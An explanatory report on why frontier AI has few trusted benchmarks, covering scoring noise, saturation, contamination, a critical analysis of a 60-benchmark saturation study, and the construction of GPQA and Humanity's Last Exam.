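# Why frontier AI has few trusted benchmarks, and how that limits measuring what models can do

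## What a benchmark measures and why few are trusted

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many models to compare their scores. The tasks may be a few hundred multiple-choice chemistry questions, or a collection of real software bugs that a model has to repair. Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, or eval, a term that covers any structured test of a model, including trials with human users and expert review. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products. Regulators rely on benchmarks too. The European Union's AI Act mentions them as indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, as the evaluation researcher Anka Reuel explains in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* The Act also requires developers to evaluate such models by standardised methods, but El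 Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, found that it gives little guidance on what those methods are.

A benchmark is canonical if most developers report it and most outsiders accept it as evidence of a capability. In late 2026, hardly any benchmarks are canonical for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

### How a run works

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is a simple benchmark. The evaluator's software sends the model a prompt containing a question and its four options, and the model returns text. A grader then decides whether the answer passes. Here the grader is a few lines of code that find the chosen letter and compare it with an answer key. Programming tasks are usually graded by software tests, and reports and essays by a person or a second language model, called an "LLM judge". The score is the share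 of tasks passed.

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it through these steps. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, as the AI developer Anthropic notes in its engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

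One model can have several scores on the same benchmark, depending on how it is run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, lists four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Each uses a different prompt wording, and their default "temperature", which sets how random the model's output is, ranges from 0 to 1. Varying the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss gave averages between 74% and 80%, but with so few questions, that difference could be due to chance. Agents' scores are more sensitive to the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark made from real bug reports, changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

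Scores also depend on the budget a model is given, including computing resources and the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found a gap of 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced computer setups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Gaps between the top models are sometimes smaller than that. With multiple attempts, the same agent's score also depends on how successes are counted. An agent that solves a task three times in four will succeed in all of three attempts 42% of the time, and in at least one of the three 98% of the time.

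Even with every setting fixed, a score is an estimate. Suppose a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, and treat the questions as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error of the score is then

sqrt(s(1 − s)/n)

A model that scores 90% on 200 questions has a standard error of sqrt(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, or roughly 4 points either way, so a rival model at 93% may be no better. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The margin covers only chance, so it doesn't account for errors in the answer key, which also shift the score.

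In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much agent benchmark scores vary by chance. They collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, with three models and two scaffolds, and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single run.

### Five conditions for a canonical benchmark

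To serve as a common standard, a benchmark has to measure what it is meant to measure, distinguish the best models from one another, stay out of their training data, be graded correctly, and be run by someone outsiders trust. Other lists overlap with this one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds the problem of sensitivity to prompt wording.

Psychologists call the first of these properties construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Anthropic offered a score of 87% on GPQA as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning" in its model Claude Opus 4.5. Reuel doubted this, because GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in three sciences and a model might pick the right option without much reasoning. A user might read even more into the score and conclude that the model can write a research paper. Small changes to a test can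 also expose a weak link between score and ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which performance shifted drastically when researchers paraphrased a question or changed the names in an arithmetic problem, even though the names don't affect the calculation.

A benchmark separates the best models only while it has headroom, a gap between the best current score and the highest score it can meaningfully give. When the gap closes and the top models all score alike, the benchmark is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation across 60 benchmarks. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, advises designers to build benchmarks on which frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and considers a test useless from the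 start if the best model already scores 80%.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recite an answer instead of solving the problem. Public tests spread across the web, and developers train on the web, so contamination can happen without bad intent. SWE-bench Verified lost its standing because of contamination, and its replacement lasted less than five months. Keeping the questions secret helps less than one might expect. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that a benchmark is almost by definition something a computer can check, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on such problems. A team that has never seen the test can still create practice problems that closely resemble it, and the score then rises faster than the broader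 ability.

Graders can pass bad work or fail good work. Anthropic describes a task that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so a competent agent could fail. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader marked it as a failure. Questions can also be faulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives rates of invalid questions from 2% in a mathematics portion of the benchmark MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But the chart behind these figures plots "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a detection method ranked most suspicious. The rate for GSM8K as a whole is therefore probably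 far lower.

Developers who test their own models have an interest in high scores. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* calls evaluation adversarial because somebody always gains by distorting the metric. Stanford HAI notes that some models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports, but Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs. Independent checks also require access to the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get, and that their access depends on the developers' goodwill.

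Each of these conditions is manageable on its own, but they conflict with each other. Publishing the questions lets outsiders find errors in the answer key, but it also lets the questions leak into training data. Keeping the test secret avoids that leak, but then everyone must trust whoever holds it, and the questions still have to be sent to a computer that runs the model. For open models, Epoch AI points out that the developer's own service is the natural reference for a correct score, though it often gives weaker guarantees of data security than other hosts do. Those other hosts introduce errors of their own, such as answers cut off halfway. Realism also conflicts with cheap grading. Real work has many acceptable results, so a test based on it needs expert graders. If a program can grade the test instead, a developer can also train a model on it.

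Headroom costs money. Harder tasks take longer to write, and fewer people are able to check the answers. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular security benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy those flaws on the exploit market at $50,000 to $100,000 each. At that price 200 tasks would cost $10 million to $20 million, and a score of 90% on them would still carry a margin of 4 points. (One AI company waved the problem away and said its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself.)

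Maintaining a benchmark after launch also costs money. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed saturated tasks, repaired others and reset the limits on time, processors and memory. These changes keep a benchmark usable, but scores on the new version can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

### Three standards that wore out

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, became the standard benchmark for image recognition after a neural network won its 2012 contest by a wide margin, and it guided the field for years. The equivalent for language was GLUE, a set of nine text-understanding tasks released in 2018. According to the essay *Successful language model evals*, practically every language paper of the time used GLUE or its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The essay argues that an eval succeeds when breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it. *YourBench*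 (2025) recounts that models quickly outgrew these tests, in some cases passing the human score within months. Few researchers concluded that the models now understood language better than people do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the gap between scores and understanding to competition on leaderboards, which produced models tuned more to the test than to the ability it was meant to measure.

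MMLU followed in 2020, with multiple-choice questions in subjects from history and law to genetics. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%, and since 2024 every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%. Lee suggests that differences within that range could be random noise. Sampling error alone would not explain them, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and the formula above gives a margin of only half a point. Faulty questions and differences in how each developer runs the test are more likely causes. Companies have since stopped reporting the score.

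### Talk of a crisis

In a March 2025 post on X, cited by Kearns, Karpathy wrote that there was "an evaluation crisis" and added, "I don't really know what metrics to look at right now." *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, an essay from 2024, had already described a benchmark crisis in which only a handful of canonical tests were left, and even those were in doubt. By 2026 companies were saying it too. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network-equipment maker Cisco, told Axios that "there is a crisis in benchmarking" and that if everyone scores 95%, the companies may be training on the test. Cisco had just built an internal benchmark for its own security models, so Karbasi had a reason to criticize the public ones. The evaluators who complain of too little time and access may well be right, but they also have an interest in the matter because they sell or depend on evaluation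 work.

A more systematic review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), led by the Oxford Internet Institute, started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded what each article set out to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what it claimed.

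Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. The rest didn't help readers judge whether a 3-point lead was more than chance. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most defined the ability they were testing, but Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". About 39% chose at least some of their tasks because the data were easy to get, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

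Some of these codes rest on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The 16% figure is among the more reliable results, since reviewers only had to check whether an article reports a margin of error. The review also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, so it is a better guide to how researchers build tests than to the dozen or so benchmarks that developers include in their release tables.

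Some would count a saturated benchmark as a success. If the test is valid and the best models pass nearly all of it, they have learned what it was designed to test. MMLU scores took five years to rise from just above chance to near the maximum, which is a decent lifespan for a benchmark. Saturated tests can also reveal when a model gets worse. Anthropic moves tasks that its agents have mastered into a regression suite, a set of checks that should pass almost every time, so any drop shows that something has broken. On this view, a field that keeps running out of tests is progressing quickly and should write harder ones.

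That is largely right about valid tests. It doesn't hold when the scores came from leaked answers or practice on near-copies, and outsiders can't tell the two kinds of saturation apart. Even a valid test, once saturated, can no longer show which of two frontier models is stronger or how far either one's ability exceeds what the test measures.

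## Sixty benchmarks compared: what saturation is and what predicts it

The histories of GLUE and MMLU alone can't show which features make a benchmark last. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 language-model benchmarks in a paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. By their measure, 29 of the 60 show high or very high saturation. They also tested several common beliefs about how to make a benchmark last, such as that hiding the questions helps, and found little support for most of them. These results depend heavily on how one measures saturation.

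### The sample

The team found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 technical reports and model cards (developers' published descriptions of their models) from January 2022 to November 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. To qualify, a benchmark from this list had to appear in at least five reports, use only text, and have public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a leaderboard with recent results. A search of highly cited papers added only two candidates. The team then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, such as in languages other than English.

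Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, how many questions it has, who wrote them, the answer format and any known faults. A second person reviewed each entry. The researchers also copied the top five scores from a public leaderboard.

The sample gives a good picture of the tests that developers advertise, but it isn't random, so the 29 of 60 can't be read as a rate for benchmarks in general. The 60 also aren't independent. Six are versions of MMLU: the original, a harder one, a corrected one and three in other languages. Statistical tests that treat all 60 as separate cases therefore overstate the evidence. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that some leaderboards use different test setups and that many leave out new models, so the "top five" may be last year's best models.

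### Saturation and stagnation

The study defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and the best score is near the maximum possible. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and it can become useful again when better models arrive. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

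The definition of saturation does not use human performance, because many benchmarks have no reliable human baseline and a test can still distinguish between models after they all pass the human score.

Saturation is hard to tell from stagnation because a benchmark's ceiling is usually unknown. MMLU is an exception, since researchers have estimated its share of faulty questions. For the other benchmarks, the team used the highest score any model had reached as a stand-in for the ceiling. By that standard the best model is always at the ceiling, so the second condition is always met.

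### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the scores of the first-ranked and fifth-ranked models, *s1* and *s5*, with the uncertainty in that gap. Both scores are fractions, and *n* is the number of questions. The calculation has four steps.

First, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with a smaller "effective" number, its square root:

n_eff = n^0.5

They do this to keep the size of the test from dominating the result. The next step is the standard error of the gap, which combines the errors of the two scores:

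SE = sqrt(s1(1 − s1)/n_eff + s5(1 − s5)/n_eff)

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised gap:

R = (s1 − s5)/SE

Finally, an exponential turns R into a number between 0 and 1:

index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap widens, the index falls towards 0. The team sorts the results into five bins: very low (under 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

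On a benchmark with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, the best model might score 94% and the fifth 91%. The effective number of questions is about 14.1, so the standard error of the gap is sqrt((0.0564 + 0.0819)/14.1), or 9.9 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 0.30 standard errors, which gives a saturation score of exp(−0.30²), or about 0.91. That counts as very high saturation.

If the calculation uses all 198 questions instead of the square root of that number, the standard error shrinks to 2.6 points, R rises to 1.14, and the index drops to about 0.28. The test then counts as having low saturation, even though the scores are the same.

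### How far the index can be trusted

Neither label quite fits this benchmark. By the usual statistical standard, a gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as more than chance. With all 198 questions, that means 5.2 points, so the test can't separate the two models, which are 3 points apart. Any index above about 0.02 corresponds to a gap that fails this standard, so "low saturation" is a misleading name for an index of 0.28.

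The same recalculation can be done for the five benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues use as illustrations. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. LiveBench is a general test whose makers regularly replace the questions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions. The last two columns below use the full number of questions.

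| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Index with full n | R with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) | 4.2 |
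| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) | 8.7 |

All five benchmarks move to a different bin. The published index indicates high saturation on LiveCodeBench, although the gap is 2.9 ordinary standard errors, which is probably too large to be due to chance.

The paper's sensitivity analysis shows the same problem across the whole sample. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. When they ignored test size, 23.3% did. Even comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth moved more than half of the benchmarks to a different bin. The ranking from least to most saturated was much more stable, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92 (1 would be an identical order). The team concludes that the values may shift slightly while the order stays stable. The claim about order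 is fair, but LiveCodeBench's fall from 0.77 to almost nothing isn't a slight shift.

Using every question can only lower the index, so the headline count of 29 would fall to at most 25, and probably far lower. It would be 25 only if all 14 "very high" benchmarks dropped just one bin and all 11 benchmarks that stayed in the same bin were "high".

The square root still helps when a benchmark can't separate the models at all. Suppose five models are equally good and luck affects each one separately. Even so, their best and worst measured scores will typically be about 1.6 standard errors apart. With the full number of questions, the index would then be around 0.07, or "low". With the square root and 198 questions, it would be around 0.8, which is correctly "high". The bins were drawn to suit the square-root version, so a different formula would need different bins.

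The square root also roughly accounts for errors that don't shrink as a test gets longer, such as differences in prompts and scaffolds between leaderboard entries. A fixed error term added to the formula would represent these more directly. The discount limits the effect of mistakes in the data too. For example, the paper lists GPQA-Diamond as having 564 questions instead of 198. With the paper's scores of 87.7% for the first model and 82.9% for the fifth, correcting the count raises the index only from 0.80 to 0.88, and the benchmark stays in the same bin.

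A bigger weakness is that the index ignores how close scores are to the maximum. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, though its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but LiveBench still counts towards the 29. A new test can also have a high index. If the best model solves 2% of 300 very hard problems and the fifth solves 1%, the index is about 0.94. A designer who follows Press's advice to launch with very low scores may therefore produce a test that is already "very highly saturated".

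So the index is best read as ranking benchmarks by how tightly the top models cluster. It can be used to compare groups of benchmarks, but the count of 29 depends on arbitrary choices.

### Size and age

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently across several versions of the analysis. Saturation indices were higher for older benchmarks and lower for those with more questions.

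The finding about size is partly built into the formula. If MMLU, with its 14,000 questions, had the same top scores as the 198-question example, 94% and 91%, its index would be 0.46, compared with 0.91 for the smaller test. Longer tests can resolve smaller gaps, but this follows from the mathematics of standard errors, and no survey is needed to show it. Learning whether large tests stay useful for some other reason would require comparing the raw gaps between models.

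Older benchmarks were more saturated on average, but the trend isn't statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 42.9% were at high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest. Judging from the percentages and the age chart, the oldest group has 22 benchmarks, so the difference in rates amounts to two or three of them.

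Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. It explained 88% of the variation in the index. But the version they plot has 20 terms for 60 benchmarks, and a regression with so many terms can fit well partly by chance.

The study also measures each benchmark only once. Its hypotheses are about which benchmarks saturate *faster*, but a single measurement can't distinguish a test that saturated within a year from one that took five. The sample omits tests that developers had abandoned before 2022, many of which were probably saturated, so it may understate the effect of age. It is very plausible that tests saturate with use, and MMLU's history supports this, but the 60 benchmarks add only weak evidence for it.

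Age helps explain some other patterns. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were 16 months older on average. Heavily cited benchmarks had higher saturation indices, but once the team controlled for age, the remaining correlation was 0.22 and could easily be due to chance. The number of developer reports that used a benchmark made almost no difference.

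### Authors, formats and known faults

Experts wrote the questions for 24 of the benchmarks, and paid or volunteer crowds wrote them for 18. The rest used a mix of human and automatic methods, or were entirely synthetic. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age. Their examples include ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of difficult reasoning tasks), which remained unsaturated after long use.

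This is the most useful positive finding for benchmark designers, but it is tentative. The crowdsourced tests were much older, which makes a fair comparison difficult, and the paper says only that expert design "may" help. Expert authorship also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long, since the paper classes both MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond as expert-written and both have high saturation indices. Experts may just write harder questions, in which case the extra room for scores to improve matters more than the writers' credentials.

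Asking for free-form answers didn't seem to reduce saturation. The 31 free-form benchmarks and the 28 with a fixed set of answers had similar saturation and similar ages. This goes against the common view that multiple-choice tests saturate sooner because models can guess or eliminate options.

The team also compared 14 benchmarks whose questions followed a template, such as "What is the capital of ...?", with 46 that didn't. The difference had a p-value of 0.10, meaning chance alone would produce one at least that large about a tenth of the time. With only 14 templated benchmarks, this result is inconclusive and doesn't show that templates are harmless.

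Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions. They were more saturated than the other 20, but again they were older (51.5 months against 30.9). The problems might cause saturation, or people might have had more time to find problems in older tests.

### Hidden test sets

The study's most striking claim is that keeping test data private has "no protective effect". The conference slides list the opposite view among the myths the study refutes. If the claim were right, it would matter a great deal, because hidden questions are the standard defence against contamination.

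The evidence can't support so strong a claim. The current version of the paper compares 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones. An earlier version compared 52 with 8 and reached the same conclusion. Suppose none of the 4 private benchmarks had been saturated, against 29 of the 56 public ones. Even a difference that large would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold, because 4 benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values themselves, which is a somewhat more sensitive test, but four cases are still too few to rule out a large effect.

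Even a test with secret questions can saturate, because developers can train on similar ones and models can get better at the task.

The index also doesn't measure whether scores are trustworthy, which is the main reason to keep a test private. If every developer trains on a leaked test, all the top models score near 100% and the index is high. If only one developer does so, its model pulls ahead of the rest and the index falls, so the contaminated test looks less saturated. A private test can become saturated because all the models have learned the material without training on the test. Its scores are then trustworthy, even if it lasted no longer than a public test.

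The study therefore gives designers no reason to publish their questions. At most, it warns them not to rely on secrecy alone.

### Reasons for a plateau

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself, because it can reflect either mastery or a test that is too small or too narrow. Schmon goes further in *Measuring the Ruler* and argues that saturation is evidence about whether a benchmark still measures what it is supposed to. On this view, a score supports a claim about an ability only if someone has validated the test for that system, so the same benchmark can justify different conclusions about two systems that developers optimised differently. Schmon uses MMLU, GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval as examples, and proposes a short report that benchmark papers could use to address the problem.

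A harder test is not the right response to every plateau. If models reached the top by practising on near-copies of the test, the same is likely to happen with a harder version. Validating a test separately for each model could reveal this, but it is expensive, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training for outsiders to do it.

A plateau may also reflect which models people compare. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each amount of computation used in a model's initial training, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then checked whether estimates from one period held for models released in the next.

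For four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the estimates held up well, and models trained with a given amount of computation seemed to have a stable limit on their scores. On hard mathematics problems, however, newer models kept passing the old limit without more computation. The estimated limit on GPQA for models trained with 10^24 operations was 42%, but the five frontier models that Akhtar and colleagues list for GPQA-Diamond all scored above 80%. A cluster of models around 42% would therefore have been a sign of stagnation in those models, not saturation of the test.

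Zhang and colleagues also found no clear evidence that leaked questions had raised frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. So rapid gains on a public test needn't come from contamination, though this kind of check can miss training on similar problems.

### Keeping a benchmark useful

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger or harder tests, regular updates, and margins of error on leaderboards. They also recommend that designers set rules in advance for revising or retiring a benchmark. Margins of error are the easiest of these changes to adopt.

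Regular updates have a more mixed record. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new questions over time, and their published indices are 0.99 and 0.77. New questions protect against leaked answers, but if they are no harder than the old ones, the top models' scores will stay close together.

Retirement rules matter most where governments rely on benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation can go out of date faster than officials can revise them. They consider a saturated benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a model's abilities is settled. If a regulator used the index to retire every benchmark with "very high" saturation, the fate of the 198-question test would depend on whether the formula used the square root of *n* or *n* itself. A rule that stated the smallest gap a benchmark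 must be able to detect, in percentage points, would avoid that choice.

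## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: questions written by experts

Akhtar and colleagues found tentative evidence that tests written by experts saturate more slowly than other tests. The two best-known examples are GPQA, from 2023, and Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025. Both consist of short questions with a single correct answer, which experts wrote to be too hard for the models of the day. They differ mainly in how their makers checked the answers. The GPQA team paid other experts to solve every question. The team behind Humanity's Last Exam used AI models to screen out easy questions, and its human reviewers spent only a few minutes on each of the rest.

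### How experts wrote and checked GPQA

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". "Google-proof" means that a capable person can't find the answer just by searching the web. Researchers led by David Rein at New York University hired experts in biology, physics and chemistry to write the questions.

After an expert wrote a question, a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question once, and a third expert tried to answer it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted web access. If the experts agreed on an answer, the question probably had a single correct one, and if the outsiders failed, the question was hard and its answer wasn't easy to look up.

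Across all the questions, the expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the other cases the validator admitted to a mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%. Up to 26% of the questions could therefore have been faulty, though some validators probably made mistakes without noticing. The outsiders scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

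The main version has 448 questions, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, but most developers report scores on the 198-question Diamond subset. A question entered Diamond only if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. It also had to stump at least two of the three outsiders, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. On its own, that last condition would have favoured faulty questions, since outsiders rarely pick an answer that is wrongly marked as correct. Requiring the experts to agree kept most of those questions out.

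Writing and validating the questions cost about $120,000, not counting the researchers' salaries. The experts earned nearly $100 an hour, and each question took about two hours of paid work: 30 minutes to write it, 15 for each expert validator and 20 for each outsider. That comes to about $200 a question, or $600 for each of the 198 in Diamond.

The experts' 65% is their score on the full collection, but people often compare it with models' scores on Diamond, as Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* does. On Diamond, the experts scored 81.3%, according to LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks. Even this figure is a poor human baseline, because the team chose the Diamond questions partly by whether the same experts had answered them correctly.

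### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, ran GPQA Diamond on more than 130 models. These are some of its results:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 59.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% |
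| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |

By September 2026, 26 models had scored between 90% and 95.5%, and the February model still led. With 198 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the test could no longer rank most of these models. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. The highest score that Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

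Models may have no room left to improve on GPQA Diamond. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions are invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score 94%, and the score of 96.3% is within the margin of error of that.

Models can also do better than chance on a faulty question. One physics question in GPQA misuses a technical term and has an error in a formula, but a physicist could still tell which option the writer intended. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore mean a model is better at predicting the writers' mistakes, or that it has seen the published answers.

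### Epoch AI's argument from GPQA

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argues that GPQA proves a benchmark can outlast a change in the type of model. GPQA came out in late 2023, before the current form of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores jumped with o1, one of the first such models, but Burnham thinks the test wasn't really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after its release. Some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were saturated as soon as o1 appeared.

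Burnham credits the effort that went into GPQA, especially having experts test each other's questions. More capable models will require more expensive tests, but Burnham thinks the information they provide is worth the price and suggests measuring benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue.

The scores support a weaker claim, that GPQA lasted because it still had a lot of headroom when reasoning models arrived. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 came out six months apart, on either side of that change, and o3 scored 25 points higher. That is more than two-thirds of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to the 95.5% at the top of the table. GPQA then lasted about another year. It is also a single example, which Burnham chose because it had lasted. Epoch AI builds benchmarks itself, so it has an interest in concluding that they are worth paying for.

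Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA's format obsolete. Benchmarks in this format use text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. Epoch AI advises designers to give up at least one of these features, for example by using images, much longer tasks, or problems that no human has solved.

### How contributors and models built Humanity's Last Exam

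The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, launched Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the exam as an attempt to make the final closed-ended academic benchmark. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

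Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions in over 100 subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the others require a short exact answer, which a language model compares with the answer key. One contributor asked how many pairs of tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds.

Before submitting a question to Humanity's Last Exam, contributors had to test it on several frontier models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other versions of o1 if the question had no image. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

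Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers and a group of trained reviewers made the final selection. The reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. They were instructed to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, and could stop there if they lacked the knowledge to go further.

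After the launch, the organisers paid people to report errors and hired students to solve a sample of the questions in full. They also removed questions that models could answer only by searching the web. They finalised the set of 2,500 questions in April 2025.

### Why the filter lets errors through

A model can be marked wrong because a question is hard or because its answer key is wrong. The filter keeps the question in either case, so it removes most questions with correct answer keys but almost none of those with wrong ones.

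Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key. Models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so filtering out the questions they get right leaves 190. They match the wrong answer on only 2% of the faulty questions, so 49 of those remain. Faulty questions now make up 49 of the 239 left, or about 20%, up from 5%.

In general, if *e* is the initial share of faulty questions, *a* is the models' accuracy on sound questions and *f* is the rate at which they match a wrong key, the faulty share after filtering is

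e(1 − f) / [e(1 − f) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

The problem gets worse as models improve. If they could answer 95% of the sound questions instead of 80%, only about 48 sound questions would pass the filter, along with the same 49 faulty ones. About half of the remaining questions would then have a wrong answer key. Filtering against several models at once has a similar effect, because a sound question is kept only if every model gets it wrong.

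In the real exam, about 19% of attempts passed the filter, compared with 24% of questions in the example. Contributors, who could win prize money, could also revise a question and try again until the models failed. An edit that accidentally made the question wrong or ambiguous would help it pass. Reviewers can catch these flaws only if they have time to work out the answers.

### Scores on the exam

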